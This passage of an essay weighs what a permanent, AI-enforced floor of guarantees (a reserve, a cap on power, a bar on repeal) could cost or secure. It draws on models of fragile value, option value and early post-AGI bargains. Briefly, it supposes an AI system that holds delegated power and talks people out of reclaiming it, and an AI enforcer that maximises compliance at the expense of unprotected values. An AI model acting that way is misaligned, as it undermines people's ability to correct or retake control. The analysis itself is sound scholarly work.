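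The poverty figures also partly support the argument from abundance. Between 1990 and 2015, the number of people in extreme poverty fell by 1.1 billion, mostly because economic growth brought poor people better jobs and harvests. This required no global guarantee, but growth helped them largely because employers needed their work. If AI can do all the work more cheaply, people who own nothing will depend on taxes, gifts or a guarantee.

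Gifts might meet the floor if the economy grew enough. Suppose donors kept giving 0.26% of their income, but that income was a thousand times as large. Spending just a hundredth of their aid on the poorest people would cover today's $318 billion more than five times over. A reserve of fixed size becomes easier to provide each year the economy grows, and eventually it might need only a few generous people. The floor is most likely to bind in the early years, when many people could lose their jobs before the world had become that rich.

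### Whether abundance removes the motive to seize power

Meeting the cap voluntarily requires people to resist taking more, which is different from being willing to give. *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* argues that a huge increase in resources would make greed less tempting. Suppose two powers each hold half of everything, and total resources are about to grow a thousandfold. If each doubling of wealth is worth the same amount to them, sharing the growth equally gives each about ten doublings, while seizing 90% of the total would give one of them fewer than eleven. If a failed attempt left the attacker with only its original wealth, attacking would be worthwhile only with more than a 92% chance of success.

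With linear preferences, a 56% chance would be enough. The cap is therefore most likely to constrain people who want as much as possible, including those with excellent reasons. Abundance also does little to satisfy people who want power over others for its own sake, as *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* concedes.

### When the floor binds mainly in bad futures

A floor can be well worth having even if some good futures would break it. Suppose the chance of a good future is 50%, one in ten good futures would break the floor, and complying would reduce the value of those futures by a fifth. Good futures then lose 2% of their value on average, and the floor has to raise the chance of a good future by about one percentage point to make up for this loss. If every good future lost a fifth of its value, the floor would have to raise the chance by 12.5 points.

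The floor could easily raise the chance of a good future by more than one percentage point. If it turned one bad future in twenty into a good one, perhaps by stopping a coup, it would raise that chance by 2.5 points. Even after subtracting the losses in good futures where people would rather break the floor, expected value would rise by about 3%.

This calculation assumes that the floor holds in bad futures, where powerful people want to break it. A floor that lasts only as long as the powerful agree to it would foreclose no value in good futures, but it also wouldn't protect anyone once the powerful turned against it. A floor strong enough to stop a dictator would also stop people with a good reason to change it. The floor can therefore give strong protection while foreclosing little value only if good reasons to break it are rare, or if its terms allow for them.

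### Good futures that would break the floor

People might freely give up a status that the floor guarantees. Forethought expects some people to stay human, while others enhance their bodies or move their minds onto computers and then take on any of a million forms. Someone might want to join a larger mind, or decide after several thousand years that their life is complete. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* doesn't count such choices as extinction if humans make them with full information, and it would be odd for a floor to treat them as violations.

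A reserve that nobody can give up would waste very little energy in these cases, but it would override people's choices about their own lives. If people could sell their shares, a few buyers might end up owning the reserve, as happened with shares in Russian companies. The clause could let people decline their share and claim it back later, but not sell it. Some of the resources would then have to stay available in case people changed their minds, but this amount would be small when a share is only a megawatt.

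A cap on power is harder to reconcile with people giving up power voluntarily. After long reflection, nearly everyone might ask the same AI system to manage their affairs, because it does so wisely and they can dismiss it whenever they like. The system would then hold far more than its permitted share of power, even though nobody had seized any. A cap that applied only to power people couldn't take back would permit this arrangement. But somebody would have to check that people could take the power back, and a system that capable might be able to talk them out of trying.

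The floor's terms may also fit new forms of life badly. If a million people merged into a single mind, they might count as one actor under the cap and exceed it, even though their combined resources hadn't changed. The reserve would also need a rule about copies. If a person now alive becomes a thousand digital people, one claim could be divided among them, since giving each a full claim would strain the reserve and giving them none would punish the person for changing.

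The largest losses would come from a floor that kept humans in charge. In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse contrasts two views of a great future. On the "humanity forever" view, great futures have recognisably human values, and a world run by AI successors might lack what people now care about. On the "worthy successor" view, great futures have to be radically different from humanity today, perhaps in who lives there as well as in what they value. A permanent human veto over all major decisions would foreclose almost no value on the first view, but might foreclose nearly all of it on the second. A reserve for people now alive would foreclose very little on either view.

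## Can a cheap guarantee still rule out most of the value?

A permanent human veto could forfeit a great deal of value even though it would use up no galaxies and delay no spacecraft. A reserve removes some resources and leaves people free to use the rest as they like, whereas a rule about how people may use resources can apply in every galaxy they settle. If such a rule halves the value of every galaxy, it loses as much on a linear view as a reserve that wastes ten billion galaxies.

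### How one flaw can spoil a good future

In Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that a single flaw can easily ruin an otherwise excellent future. They define "eutopia" as a future at least 90% as good as the best feasible one. Most people since the start of farming have lived in societies with some mix of slavery, the subjugation of women, cruel punishments and rigid ranks set by birth, and often the wrong wasn't obvious even to the victims. Tens of billions of farmed animals now live in misery every year, which may cancel out most or all of the gains in human wellbeing. Environmentalists, socialists and opponents of abortion would each name a different practice as the great wrong of our time, but on most moral outlooks there is at least one.

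To explain how one flaw can matter so much, they suggest that the value of the future is a product of several fairly independent factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity. A future full of happy, free clones might still fall far short because it lacks diversity. If a future scores 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 on six factors, the average is 0.78 but the product is only 0.021. The product of the other five scores, leaving out the 0.03, is 0.71.

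Suppose each factor is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, independently of the others. Each factor then averages 0.5, but with N factors the expected value of the future is 2^−N, or about 0.03 for five factors. In the five-factor case, three-quarters of futures have a value below 0.034, half are below 0.01, and only one in a thousand is above 0.48.

These scores need rescaling so that the best feasible future, taken as the 99.99th percentile, is worth 1. In the five-factor model, that future has a raw score of about 0.64, so the average future is worth about 5% as much. This happens to match the low end of MacAskill's estimate. Only about one future in 160 is mostly-great.

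Personal wealth follows a similar pattern, perhaps because getting very rich takes talent, effort, connections and luck all at once. Wellbeing may follow it too. Someone with money, friends and good health but severe depression may be closer in wellbeing to an average person than to the happiest people.

### What a clause does to the product

Suppose a floor permanently fixes one of the five factors. If it holds that factor at 0.99, an otherwise perfect future loses 1% of its value. At 0.03, the same future loses 97%, and neither guarantee has to use any resources.

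The floor can raise or lower expected value, depending on where it fixes the factor. Without the floor, the factor would have averaged 0.5, so fixing it at 0.99 nearly doubles expected value, from 0.031 to 0.062. Fixing it at 0.03 cuts expected value by 94%, to about 0.002. In this model, a clause raises expected value if it fixes its factor anywhere above 0.5, even though it rules out the very best futures.

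Small losses also accumulate. A hundred clauses that each lose 1% of the value leave only 37% of it. Each clause might pass the break-even rule on its own. But after 69 of them less than half the value remains, and if good futures had a 50% chance to begin with, even a floor that made one certain would lower the expected value. This is a strong reason to keep the list short. The losses multiply this way only if the clauses harm different factors, and a hundred clauses that all restrict the same thing may do little more damage than one.

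The loss also depends on where a clause applies. On a linear view, factors multiply within a galaxy, but the values of different galaxies are added together. A clause that ruined the Milky Way and applied nowhere else would foreclose almost none of the value, while the same clause on board every spacecraft could foreclose nearly all of it. The nightwatchman's code would therefore need far more careful wording than a law for Earth.

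### Mistakes a floor could make permanent

Moorhouse and MacAskill list about a dozen subjects on which a rich, free and contented society could go badly wrong. They don't claim to know the right answers, and they think many of these subjects have no option that is safe on most reasonable moral views. A floor that took a position on any of them might make a mistake permanent.

One possible mistake is to ban the most valuable things. A broadly liberal society might ban some experiences as unnatural or a threat to order, much as nearly every country now bans most recreational drugs. Suppose the best use of a galaxy is worth 100 and the next best is worth 5. Banning the best one loses 95% of the value, even if thousands of other uses remain legal. A clause against "degrading" or "unnatural" minds could accidentally ban the best use.

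Nobody knows whether the best uses are that much better than the rest, but Moorhouse and MacAskill think it likely. They cite a survey in which more than half of the respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. They also quote Bertrand Russell, who wrote that he would often have given up the rest of life for a few hours of the joy of love, though they suspect he exaggerated somewhat. Both are thin evidence about minds that don't exist yet. More generally, they argue that matter and energy can be used in an enormous number of ways, and that very few of these are likely to come close to the best.

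The allocation of space is hard to correct later, because the first wave of settlers may take nearly everything that will ever be available. If resources go to whoever arrives first, a few people may end up with almost all of them. If everyone gets an equal share and can't trade it, much of the space will go to people who have no use for it or who use it to do harm. A ban on selling shares is nearly harmless when they come from a reserve of 0.01% of the endowment. But if they cover the whole endowment, and only one owner in a thousand wants to put their share to its best use, a view that counts the other uses as nearly worthless implies that 99.9% of the value could be lost. Some environmentalists and people focused on suffering would object to any division, because they would rather leave most of the cosmos untouched.

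If people could own digital minds as they now own software, vast numbers of those minds might be much worse off than they could have been, even if few suffered. Ownership might also be wrong in itself, however much the minds enjoyed their work. But giving digital minds full voting rights is risky too, because they could soon outnumber humans and control most decisions. On views that give special importance to human values, this could mean losing almost everything worthwhile. The sample reserve covers only people now alive, so it avoids the question of which rights digital minds should have, but the cap has to specify whose power counts.

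A floor could also lock in a mistake about population ethics, the study of how to compare populations of different sizes. Suppose a planet could support either a thousand people with a wellbeing of 10 each or a million people with a wellbeing of 1 each, and a clause requires every new person to have a wellbeing of at least 10. On the total view, the small population is worth 10,000 and the large one is worth a million, so the clause loses 99% of the value. Critical-level views add each person's wellbeing above some positive threshold and subtract any shortfall below it. With a threshold of 2, the small population is worth 8,000 and the large one is worth minus a million, so the same clause prevents a very bad outcome.

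The choice between theories of wellbeing could matter just as much. Hedonism counts only how good or bad experiences feel. Objective-list theories also count things like knowledge and friendship, and preference theories count getting what you want. These theories mostly support the same ways of helping people today, since health, money and education are useful on all of them. Their implications would differ sharply once people could design new kinds of mind. A clause requiring every mind to have autonomy and room to grow would forbid "happiness machines", which live in constant bliss but have neither. That might lose almost no value on an objective-list theory, but nearly all of it on hedonism if such machines produced far more happiness from the same resources.

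The reserve also requires some definition of a good life, but that definition would apply to only eight billion people, so getting it wrong would spoil a tiny part of the endowment. MacAskill thinks that we have almost no idea what the best feasible futures would look like, and that committing to a particular vision today would be a great mistake. A floor is much less ambitious than a utopia, but any definition of a good life that applies everywhere still commits us to a particular vision.

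People might live with such a mistake forever without minding, because they could design their own and their children's preferences to be satisfied by much less than was possible. Lasting public approval therefore wouldn't show that a clause was harmless. However, Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that a society obsessed with avoiding moral errors might become so meddling and risk-averse that it stifled progress.

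### Right ingredients, wrong proportions

A floor that includes everything people value can still go wrong by giving those things the wrong weights. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista et al., 2026) studies an AI that cares about the same things as people and always prefers more of each, but trades them off differently. With enough power, it will reach an outcome where more of one thing means less of another. The paper proves that if people would rate even one such outcome very low, some AI of this kind would choose it. For example, an AI that runs a restaurant and values both meals served and customer satisfaction might serve as many meals as possible and give up on satisfaction entirely.

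The size of the loss depends on the options available. Suppose people can have an amount a of freedom and b of happiness, and value them at 2a + b, but an AI enforcer maximises a + 2b. If a and b must add up to 1, the enforcer provides only happiness, which people value at 1 when they could have had 2. If each gets harder to increase the more of it there is, so that a² + b² = 1, the enforcer chooses a mixture and people lose only 20% of the value they could have had.

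Leaving something out altogether can be worse. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) proves in a related model that anything missing from an AI's objective ends up at its minimum if the AI's optimisation settles on a final outcome.

These results apply to goals that somebody maximises, whereas a floor mostly sets limits. Guaranteeing everyone a megawatt doesn't require anyone to produce as many megawatts as possible. But an AI enforcer might treat compliance as a goal, and try to make violations as unlikely as possible instead of dealing with them as they arose. It could then sacrifice almost anything that the code didn't protect. Cross and colleagues show only that such harmful goals are possible, and don't estimate how likely training is to produce one.

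### Fussy and easygoing views

How much a bad clause forecloses also depends on how demanding the moral view is. Moorhouse and MacAskill call a view fussy if only a narrow range of futures comes close to the best by its standards, and easygoing if a wide range does. To tell the two apart, they imagine that humanity survives but people try no harder than they do today to bring about whatever is best. On a fussy view, a mostly-great future would then be very unlikely, with a chance of perhaps less than 1%. The five-factor model just qualifies as fussy, because it gives a chance of one in 160.

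| Moral view | Fussy or easygoing? | What a floor might foreclose |
|---|---|---|
| Unbounded and linear | Fussy about scale and about how people use resources | Very little through a small reserve, but nearly everything through a ban on the best uses |
| Bounded, but with a limit on the value of the whole universe, or a very high limit on what humanity adds | Fussy, because it is nearly linear in practice | The same as above |
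| Low limit on what humanity adds, with good and bad counted separately | Fussy about anything bad | Little by restricting good things, but a lot by protecting bad ones |
| Low limit on what humanity adds, with bad subtracted from good first | Easygoing | Little, unless the bad comes close to outweighing the good |

The last two rows differ only in when the bad is subtracted from the good. One unit of good is one common-sense utopia, the happy solar system described earlier, and one unit of bad is as bad as that utopia is good. Let v(x) = 1 − 2^(−x), so that one utopia gets halfway to the limit. With g units of good and b units of bad, valuing them separately gives v(g) − v(b), and subtracting first gives v(g − b).

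Suppose people settle 10^22 stars and make each one a utopia, except for one that is as bad as the others are good. If we count the good and the bad separately, the total is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so this future just misses being mostly-great. In a world with $400 trillion, the same share spent on bad things would be less than a ten-millionth of a dollar. If we instead subtract the bad from the good first, the total stays almost exactly 1, and would even if 1% of the stars were that bad.

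A clause forbidding interference in another settlement's internal affairs would use no resources. But if it prevented a rescue at that one terrible star, it would lose half the value on the separate view, and almost nothing on the linear or easygoing views. On the separate view, a ban on severe suffering could be worth more than the rest of the floor combined.

Forethought thinks easygoing views are probably wrong. Suppose the good and bad in two million galaxies cancelled exactly. If we subtract the bad from the good first, adding a utopia around a single star would turn a future no better than extinction into a mostly-great one, which seems absurd. If there is no limit on how bad things can be, these views may also favour extinction, because a small chance of a terrible future outweighs a large chance of a wonderful one. But the alternatives can imply that one terrible star cancels half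 the value of 10^22 good ones, which many people would find just as absurd.

### Is multiplying the right model?

The product is so low partly because the model treats the factors as independent. But a society that thinks carefully about digital minds will probably think carefully about wellbeing too. If all five factors always had the same score, expected value would rise from 0.03 to 0.17, without any factor improving on average. MacAskill accepts that such correlation could make the future much better.

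Correlation between the factors also makes it riskier to fix one in advance. A clause raises expected value if it fixes its factor above 0.5 when the factors are independent, but above 0.83 when they are perfectly correlated. The threshold is higher because, under perfect correlation, the most valuable futures are those where society gets everything right, and there people would have chosen something better than the clause.

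Some factors may make up for others. If value were the average of five factors, holding one at 0.03 would reduce the value of an otherwise perfect future by only 19%. Many pleasures and cultures can probably replace one another in this way. On views where value is bounded, scale can also make up for using resources inefficiently. But consciousness probably can't be replaced, at least on views where only experience matters, because a galaxy of unconscious machines would then be worthless however well they did everything else.

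The choice of five uniform factors is arbitrary too. If each factor fell between 0.9 and 1, the expected value would be about 0.77. Adding factors quickly shrinks it. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, a blog post, suggests that hundreds of factors could leave the average future with about 10^−20 of the value of the best. With factors uniform between 0 and 1, 66 would be enough. The model can therefore show how one bad clause could do great damage, but not how likely that is.

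One objection in the same post is that factors between 0 and 1 leave out futures worse than extinction, such as one where people spread suffering wildlife across the universe. The model could include such futures by letting one factor be negative, but only one, because two negatives multiply to a positive. Suppose the treatment of digital minds is equally likely to score anything from −1 to 1. Its average is zero, so the future has an expected value of zero however good the other factors are. A clause that raised every negative score to zero would lift the average to 0.25. It would foreclose no good futures, provided it correctly identified the bad ones.

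Shulman argues that if value depends on many fragile factors, fixing one still leaves the others wrong, so most of the value must lie in futures where society reliably gets things right. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a future like that, worth 0.9, and a 90% chance of a fragile future worth a millionth. Making the fragile future ten times as good adds less than 0.00001 to expected value. A floor that makes the reliable future 1% less valuable subtracts 0.0009, about a hundred times as much. MacAskill replies that this depends on the number of factors. With a hundred, Shulman's point holds, but with five, improving one factor could still matter a lot, especially if society had already got the others right.

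A fussy view still allows for futures that are neither near-best nor worthless. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* argues against sorting all futures into those two groups, and denies that this split follows from the best uses of resources being orders of magnitude better than most others. If many futures fall in between, a clause that rules out the very best use may still leave a substantial share of the value.

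### What a score near zero leaves out

In *Better Futures Highlight Week*, Tremlett (2026) invited readers of an online forum to question Moorhouse about the essays. Moorhouse concedes in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* that scoring futures as fractions of the best one can give the wrong impression. A future worth 0.00001 might be far better than the world today, with real joy, freedom and discovery, even though the score makes it sound barren. On a linear view, a floor that secured such a future while foreclosing the best one would lose almost all of the achievable value, but that future's inhabitants would still have wonderful lives.

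One reader expected the future to be neutral on average, because people will change so much, and pointed out that the essays assume it will be good. Moorhouse replied that he and MacAskill had left out negative futures to keep the argument focused, and didn't consider them unimportant or very unlikely. He also listed some more optimistic views he finds coherent. Someone might trust that the processes guiding the future will discover what is valuable. Or they might care mainly that their own part of the universe goes well and that the rest avoids anything morally repugnant. He thinks the essays make such views harder to defend than they first appear, but doesn't consider them "totally doomed". On the second view, a reserve and a ban on atrocities would secure most of what matters, and the floor would foreclose almost nothing.

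Another reader questioned the essays' comparison of eutopia to a small island that a ship is trying to reach. The reader suggested that if the ship will probably miss the island, it may be better to improve the ship and look for good waters nearby. Moorhouse agreed that chasing the best futures could backfire, for example if people concentrated power in the hope that whoever held it would choose well. He hopes that mostly the same actions will serve both aims, reaching great futures and improving ordinary ones, since concentrated power looks bad for both.

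## What is lost by binding future agents whose values may improve?

A bar on repeal increases the expected loss from every clause that might be wrong, because people can't correct the mistake once they notice it. The size of the increase depends on how often later generations would use a power of repeal well and how often they would abuse it.

### The price of an irreversible choice

Economists first valued this kind of loss when they studied land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered irreversible development. In the same year, Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. If planners wait, they can still build the road later, but once they build it they can't get the forests back. Henry proved that planners who replace uncertain benefits with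 the average benefit will make irreversible choices too often, even if they don't mind risk.

The missing item is option value, the worth of being able to choose later, after learning more. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the simplest version, with two periods. A planner decides in the first period whether to develop some land, and learns before the second how much each use is worth. Let B₀ be the second-period benefit of undeveloped land and B₁ that of developed land, and let E mean the average over everything that might turn out to be true. The option value of leaving the land alone is

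E[max(B₀, B₁)] − max(E[B₀], E[B₁])

The left-hand term is the average value the planner gets by learning the facts before picking the better use, and the right-hand term is the value of picking now, based only on the averages. The difference is never negative, because the planner can always ignore new information. It is zero if there is nothing to learn or if the planner can't act on what they learn. Fisher admits having used the averages in the past, as generations of other analysts did.

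Option value weighs against making a binding commitment but doesn't rule it out. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, concluded that an irreversible investment should go ahead once waiting costs more than the expected information is worth. The general case for caution can also fail when people are very unwilling to accept less in one period in exchange for more in another, according to *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*.

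The same formula applies to a clause in a floor. Suppose a clause has a 10% chance of being wrong. With the clause, the future is worth 100 if the clause is right and 70 if it is wrong. Without it, the future is worth 80 if the clause is right and 100 if it is wrong. The averages are 97 with the clause and 82 without it, so someone who must choose permanently should adopt it. But someone who could find out first whether the clause is right would get 100 either way. The option value is therefore 3, so making the clause permanent loses 3% of the future's value, even though adopting it is a good idea.

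### When a power of repeal is worth the risk

Fisher's formula assumes that whoever chooses later wants the same things as whoever chooses now. That is probably true of a planner deciding about a forest next year, but people a thousand years from now may want different things. If they would use their freedom to do something terrible, leaving them the choice can have negative value.

Suppose that if people can repeal the clause, they correct four mistakes in five, so the expected loss from mistakes falls from 3% to 0.6%. Suppose also that there is a 5% chance that somebody repeals a good clause for bad reasons, which loses 40% of the value of the future. That adds 2%, for a total of 2.6%, so a repealable clause is slightly better than a permanent one. If the chance of such a repeal is above 6%, the permanent clause is better.

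More generally, let e be the chance that the clause is wrong, L the share of value it then destroys, c the share of mistakes that people would correct, and H the share of value that an abusive repeal would destroy. A repealable clause is better if the chance of abuse is less than

e × c × L / H

With the numbers above, this is 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.3 / 0.4, or 6%. It rises to 12% if the clause is twice as likely to be wrong, and falls to 3% if abuse would destroy 80% of the value, or to 3.75% if people would correct only half their mistakes. These inputs are all invented, and nobody knows the real ones to within a factor of two, so the answer for a clause like this could easily go either way.

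On this test, a small reserve can safely be permanent because L is tiny on a linear view. Any universal definition of a good life should be open to repeal, because L could be most of the value. The cap is hard to judge because both L and H are large.

The chance of abuse here means the extra chance that a power of repeal creates. A permanent clause also carries some risk, since somebody might capture the institution that enforces it. If the chance of capture is 3% whatever the rules on repeal, the limit for a repealable clause is 9% in total rather than 6%.

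The risk that someone abuses a power of repeal also grows over time. Even at only 0.1% a year, it reaches 6% after about 62 years. Learning slows down once people have answered the questions that matter, but a permanent power of repeal gives every later generation a chance to abuse it.

### Why later generations might judge better

If the Romans had made their laws permanent, slavery would still be legal. Most people think morality has improved since then, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if it had finished improving just as AI made permanent laws possible.

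Later generations will also have better evidence. They may know which digital minds are conscious, what enhanced people enjoy, and how a cap on power works in practice. Forethought's paper on early agreements suggests that advanced AI could settle some long-running moral questions within a few years. If so, a short wait could be very valuable. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* says people don't yet have the wisdom to decide on the rights of AI systems or the use of space, and recommends delaying widespread space settlement partly for this reason.

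But moral progress doesn't come automatically with time. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) gives two conditions that may have driven it so far. One is open debate, which forces people to defend their views. The other is new generations who don't simply inherit their parents' opinions. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances mostly because older scientists die, and the same may be true of morality.

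Advanced technology could end both conditions. People who never die could hold power indefinitely. Parents and companies could choose the values of the minds they create, so each generation might repeat the moral errors of the one before. People could edit their own minds. A religious zealot might choose a certainty that no evidence could shake, and ordinary people might be pressured to make themselves incapable of holding views their community finds repugnant. A repealable clause would have little option value in such a society, because hardly anyone would ever see a reason to repeal it.

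Historians disagree about how much the death of leaders has mattered. Finnveden and colleagues cite an argument that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. They also cite an analysis that found the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer without ageing. The second finding suggests that longer lives alone wouldn't freeze values, though those dictators faced coups, wars and rivals that an AI-backed government might not.

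### Why they might judge worse

Values can spread because they help people win rather than because they are right. Finnveden and colleagues give the example of farming, which brought larger groups together, favoured hierarchical government, and probably made people more willing to accept inequality. Someone with the values of an egalitarian band of hunters would see that change as drift. If future technologies favour ruthless groups, later generations may be wealthier and better informed but worse judges of whether to repeal the guarantees.

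Selection also affects who makes the decision. Forethought argues that someone who becomes a global dictator is more likely than average to be sadistic, narcissistic, manipulative or psychopathic. Such a person would be especially keen to repeal a cap on power. A dictator also never has to hear an opposing argument, and so is unlikely to have a change of heart later.

Requiring a popular vote to repeal the guarantees protects them less than it seems to. Forethought imagines Stalin copying his own mind and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with the copies. A subtler ruler could design citizens who sincerely approved of the government, and wouldn't need to watch or threaten them. If designed or copied minds can vote, a huge majority for repeal may reflect only the wishes of whoever controls their manufacture.

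These dangers also weaken the assumption that, without a floor, the future stays open. Finnveden and colleagues point out that if society has any fixed yearly chance of entering a state it will never leave, it will eventually enter one. At 0.1% a year, the chance is 63% within a thousand years and more than 99.99% within ten thousand. Forethought describes how this could happen gradually, as leaders who are secure for 10 years use that time to become secure for another 20, then another 40. *Persistent Path-Dependence* estimates that events this century will remove about a third of the variance in the value of the future, and that most of this reduction will come from something other than extinction or AI takeover.

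So the alternative to a clause may be someone else's permanent rule rather than an open future. Finnveden and colleagues think some stability may be necessary to stop people from making bad values permanent, and they cite Ord's suggestion that the one thing to lock in might be minimising lock-in. The cap comes close to this because it is meant to stop any one actor from deciding everything.

Yet a floor could start the same sequence. Forethought warns that a world that agreed only on minimal moral norms might slide into much wider lock-in. The AI systems that inspect every laboratory for violations of the cap could just as easily inspect for heresy. Once an enforcer exists, adding a fourth clause takes far less effort than establishing the first three.

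### Ulysses and the mast

People sometimes bind themselves because they don't trust their own later judgment. Ulysses wanted to hear the Sirens, whose song lured sailors to their deaths, so he had his crew tie him to the mast and told them to ignore any later order to untie him. In *Ulysses Unbound*, the political theorist Jon Elster (2000) notes that many writers see constitutions the same way, as protection against the unwise decisions a political community can expect itself to make. Elster traces the comparison to Spinoza, who thought a king's fundamental laws should bind even the king and added that Ulysses later thanked his men for disobeying him.

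The comparison supports a floor only if the earlier judgment is the better one. In *Ulysses Unbound*, an essay that shares its title with Elster's book, the international relations scholar Pelc (2026) asks how the crew knew which Ulysses to trust. They had good reason to trust the earlier one, because the enchantress Circe had warned him exactly what would happen and everyone agreed that drowning was bad. But Homer's Sirens promise knowledge, so Ulysses at the mast could have claimed to have learned something important. A later generation that wants to repeal a clause will make the same claim, and it may be right.

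Binding future agents makes most sense against a temptation that people can describe in advance, such as the desire to seize power in an emergency. People who feel that desire will predictably have persuasive excuses, which favours a strict cap on power. But nobody can describe in advance what later generations will discover about consciousness or wellbeing, so a permanent definition of either would block any change of mind, including one based on those discoveries.

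Ulysses also bound only himself, and only until the ship had passed the island, whereas a floor binds people who never agreed to it, for as long as civilisation lasts. Holmes (1988), in *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy*, asks how government by consent can include a convention that takes away the consent of those who come later. National constitutions already raise this problem, but their citizens can hope that the constitution will one day fall, while people bound by an AI-enforced floor might not have that hope.

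One reply is that some bindings increase the freedom of later generations. A rule against cancelling elections restricts each generation slightly but lets every generation choose its government. The cap might also increase freedom in this way, but the bar on repeal does so only where it protects a rule that does.

### Bargains that disappear if people wait

The option-value argument for waiting is that it lets people learn. But some agreements are possible only while people don't know how things will turn out, just as nobody can insure a house after lightning has struck it. *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?*, a March 2026 Forethought paper, argues that postponing every lasting commitment would make these agreements impossible.

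In its main example, the United States and China race for overwhelming superiority, each with a 50% chance of winning. The winner will control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. Both have logarithmic utility, meaning that each tenfold increase in resources is worth the same to them. Measured in tenfold increases, winning is worth 4 and losing is worth 0, so the gamble is worth 2, the same as a guaranteed 100 units. If they agree to split everything evenly, each gets 5,000 units, which is 50 times those 100.

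A deal creates less surplus as the odds become clearer. If the United States has a chance p of winning, it will accept no less than 10^(4p) units, and China no less than 10^(4(1 − p)). The surplus is what remains of the 10,000 units after both minimums are met.

| Chance that the United States wins | Least the US will accept | Least China will accept | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
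| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 |

Both sides would accept an even split only if p is between about 8% and 92%. Outside that range, the stronger side would rather race.

Waiting therefore reduces the expected surplus, whatever the odds are now. If news next year will move p from 50% to either 90% or 10%, the surplus will fall to 6,016 in both cases. Waiting also reduces the expected surplus when one side is behind. That side should expect tomorrow's odds to equal today's on average, and a further slip would shrink the surplus by more than an equal recovery would enlarge it. The leading side has some reason to hold out for better terms, but the other side can offer them now and still be better off than if it waited, because an early deal preserves more surplus than the leader would gain by waiting.

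The example relies on logarithmic utility. A power with linear utility would value the gamble at 5,000.5 units and have no reason to settle for 5,000. The deal also doesn't create more resources in total. Forethought argues that it would benefit everyone else because, with two systems instead of one, people could compare them, trade between them, and perhaps leave one for the other.

Individuals could make similar bargains. Suppose Annie and Bob will each have 100 units if space is open to private owners and 10 if it isn't, with even odds. Annie's utility is linear and Bob's is logarithmic. If Bob promises Annie 30 units in the rich case and she promises him 8 in the poor one, her expected holding rises from 55 units to 66. Bob valued his original gamble as much as a guaranteed 31.6 units, and he values the new one as much as a guaranteed 35.5.

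People could even make trades that depend on what moral reflection reveals. Suppose there is a 10% chance that reflection will vindicate a theory on which Ava could do 100 times as much good with each unit of resources. Ava and Ben have 50 units each, and Ben doesn't care which theory is right. He agrees to give her all his units if the theory is vindicated, and she agrees to give him 6 of hers if it isn't. The good Ava expects to do nearly doubles, and Ben expects to gain slightly. An AI system that both trust could judge whether the theory was vindicated. Deals like this let people redirect resources as they learn more about morality, without changing any law.

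A reserve works like insurance, so the argument applies to it directly. Everyone has reason to want one while they might end up with nothing, and the winners will have less reason to agree to it afterwards. The same is true of the cap. But the argument covers only clauses about who gets what, because not knowing who will win helps people agree on shares, not on how to define torture. Forethought itself suggests that early deals could settle who owns resources and leave open how the owners may use them.

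### Objections to early deals, and safeguards

The main objection is that people would sign before they understood what they were giving up. Most societies don't let children take on debts or sign long employment contracts, and adults facing an AI transition may be in a similar position. The worry is about people who later see that they reasoned badly when they signed, as many Russians might have after selling their shares in state companies, rather than people who only regret losing a fair bet. If AI does all the paid work, people who made this mistake couldn't earn the money back.

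A reader of Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, a summary of the paper, raises a different problem, which is that powerful parties have often broken earlier promises. The paper answers that AI might make promises harder to break. Each side could install systems that would damage its own capabilities if it cheated, or the two could build a joint military force run by AI that was loyal only to the treaty. Each would have to check that the other's system worked as intended. Forethought is fairly unsure that any of this would work, but more hopeful than not. Private deals also face legal obstacles because common-law courts generally won't enforce a promise to hand over income from a contract that doesn't exist yet.

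Forethought proposes several safeguards besides the 10% limit on stakes. Parties might have to pass a demanding test of whether they understood the deal. Courts can already cancel contracts signed under duress or by mistake, and they could cancel deals about the far future on broader grounds. The parties could also agree in advance to cancel the deal if a later AI model judged that it was a bad idea from the start.

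Cancellation has the same weakness as repeal. Whoever does badly out of a deal will say it was misconceived, and a winner strong enough to influence the judge may get it cancelled. Forethought accepts that all its safeguards could fail and that they would block some good deals. It still concludes that allowing some early deals, with safeguards, is much better than allowing none, and it most strongly supports power-sharing between great powers.

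### Guarantees that people can revise

There are options between a permanent floor and one that any passing majority can repeal. The table compares five designs for the clause that has a 10% chance of destroying 30% of value. As before, losing a good clause destroys 40%. The figures in the middle two columns are guesses, included only to illustrate the calculation.

| Design | Mistakes corrected | Chance of losing a good clause | Expected loss |
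|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent | None | 0% | 3.0% |
| Repeal by simple majority | 80% | 5% | 2.6% |
| Repeal by supermajority | 50% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Repeal after two votes 20 years apart | 72% | 1% | 1.2% |
| Expires after 20 years unless renewed | 90% | 10% | 4.3% |

Requiring a supermajority for repeal makes abuse harder, but it also lets a minority that profits from a mistake block the correction. In this example the two effects nearly cancel. The requirement helps most when the people likely to abuse repeal are a narrow majority, and least against someone who can manufacture voters.

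Delayed amendment works well if good reasons for a change last longer than bad ones. The table uses an assumed 90% chance that a majority that has found a real mistake will still be a majority 20 years later, and an assumed 20% chance for an abusive majority. Leaving a mistake in place for another 20 years loses little value on a linear view, unless settlers are leaving for other galaxies during that time. If an abusive majority can use the 20 years to entrench itself, raising its chance of surviving to the second vote to 80%, the expected loss doubles to 2.4%.

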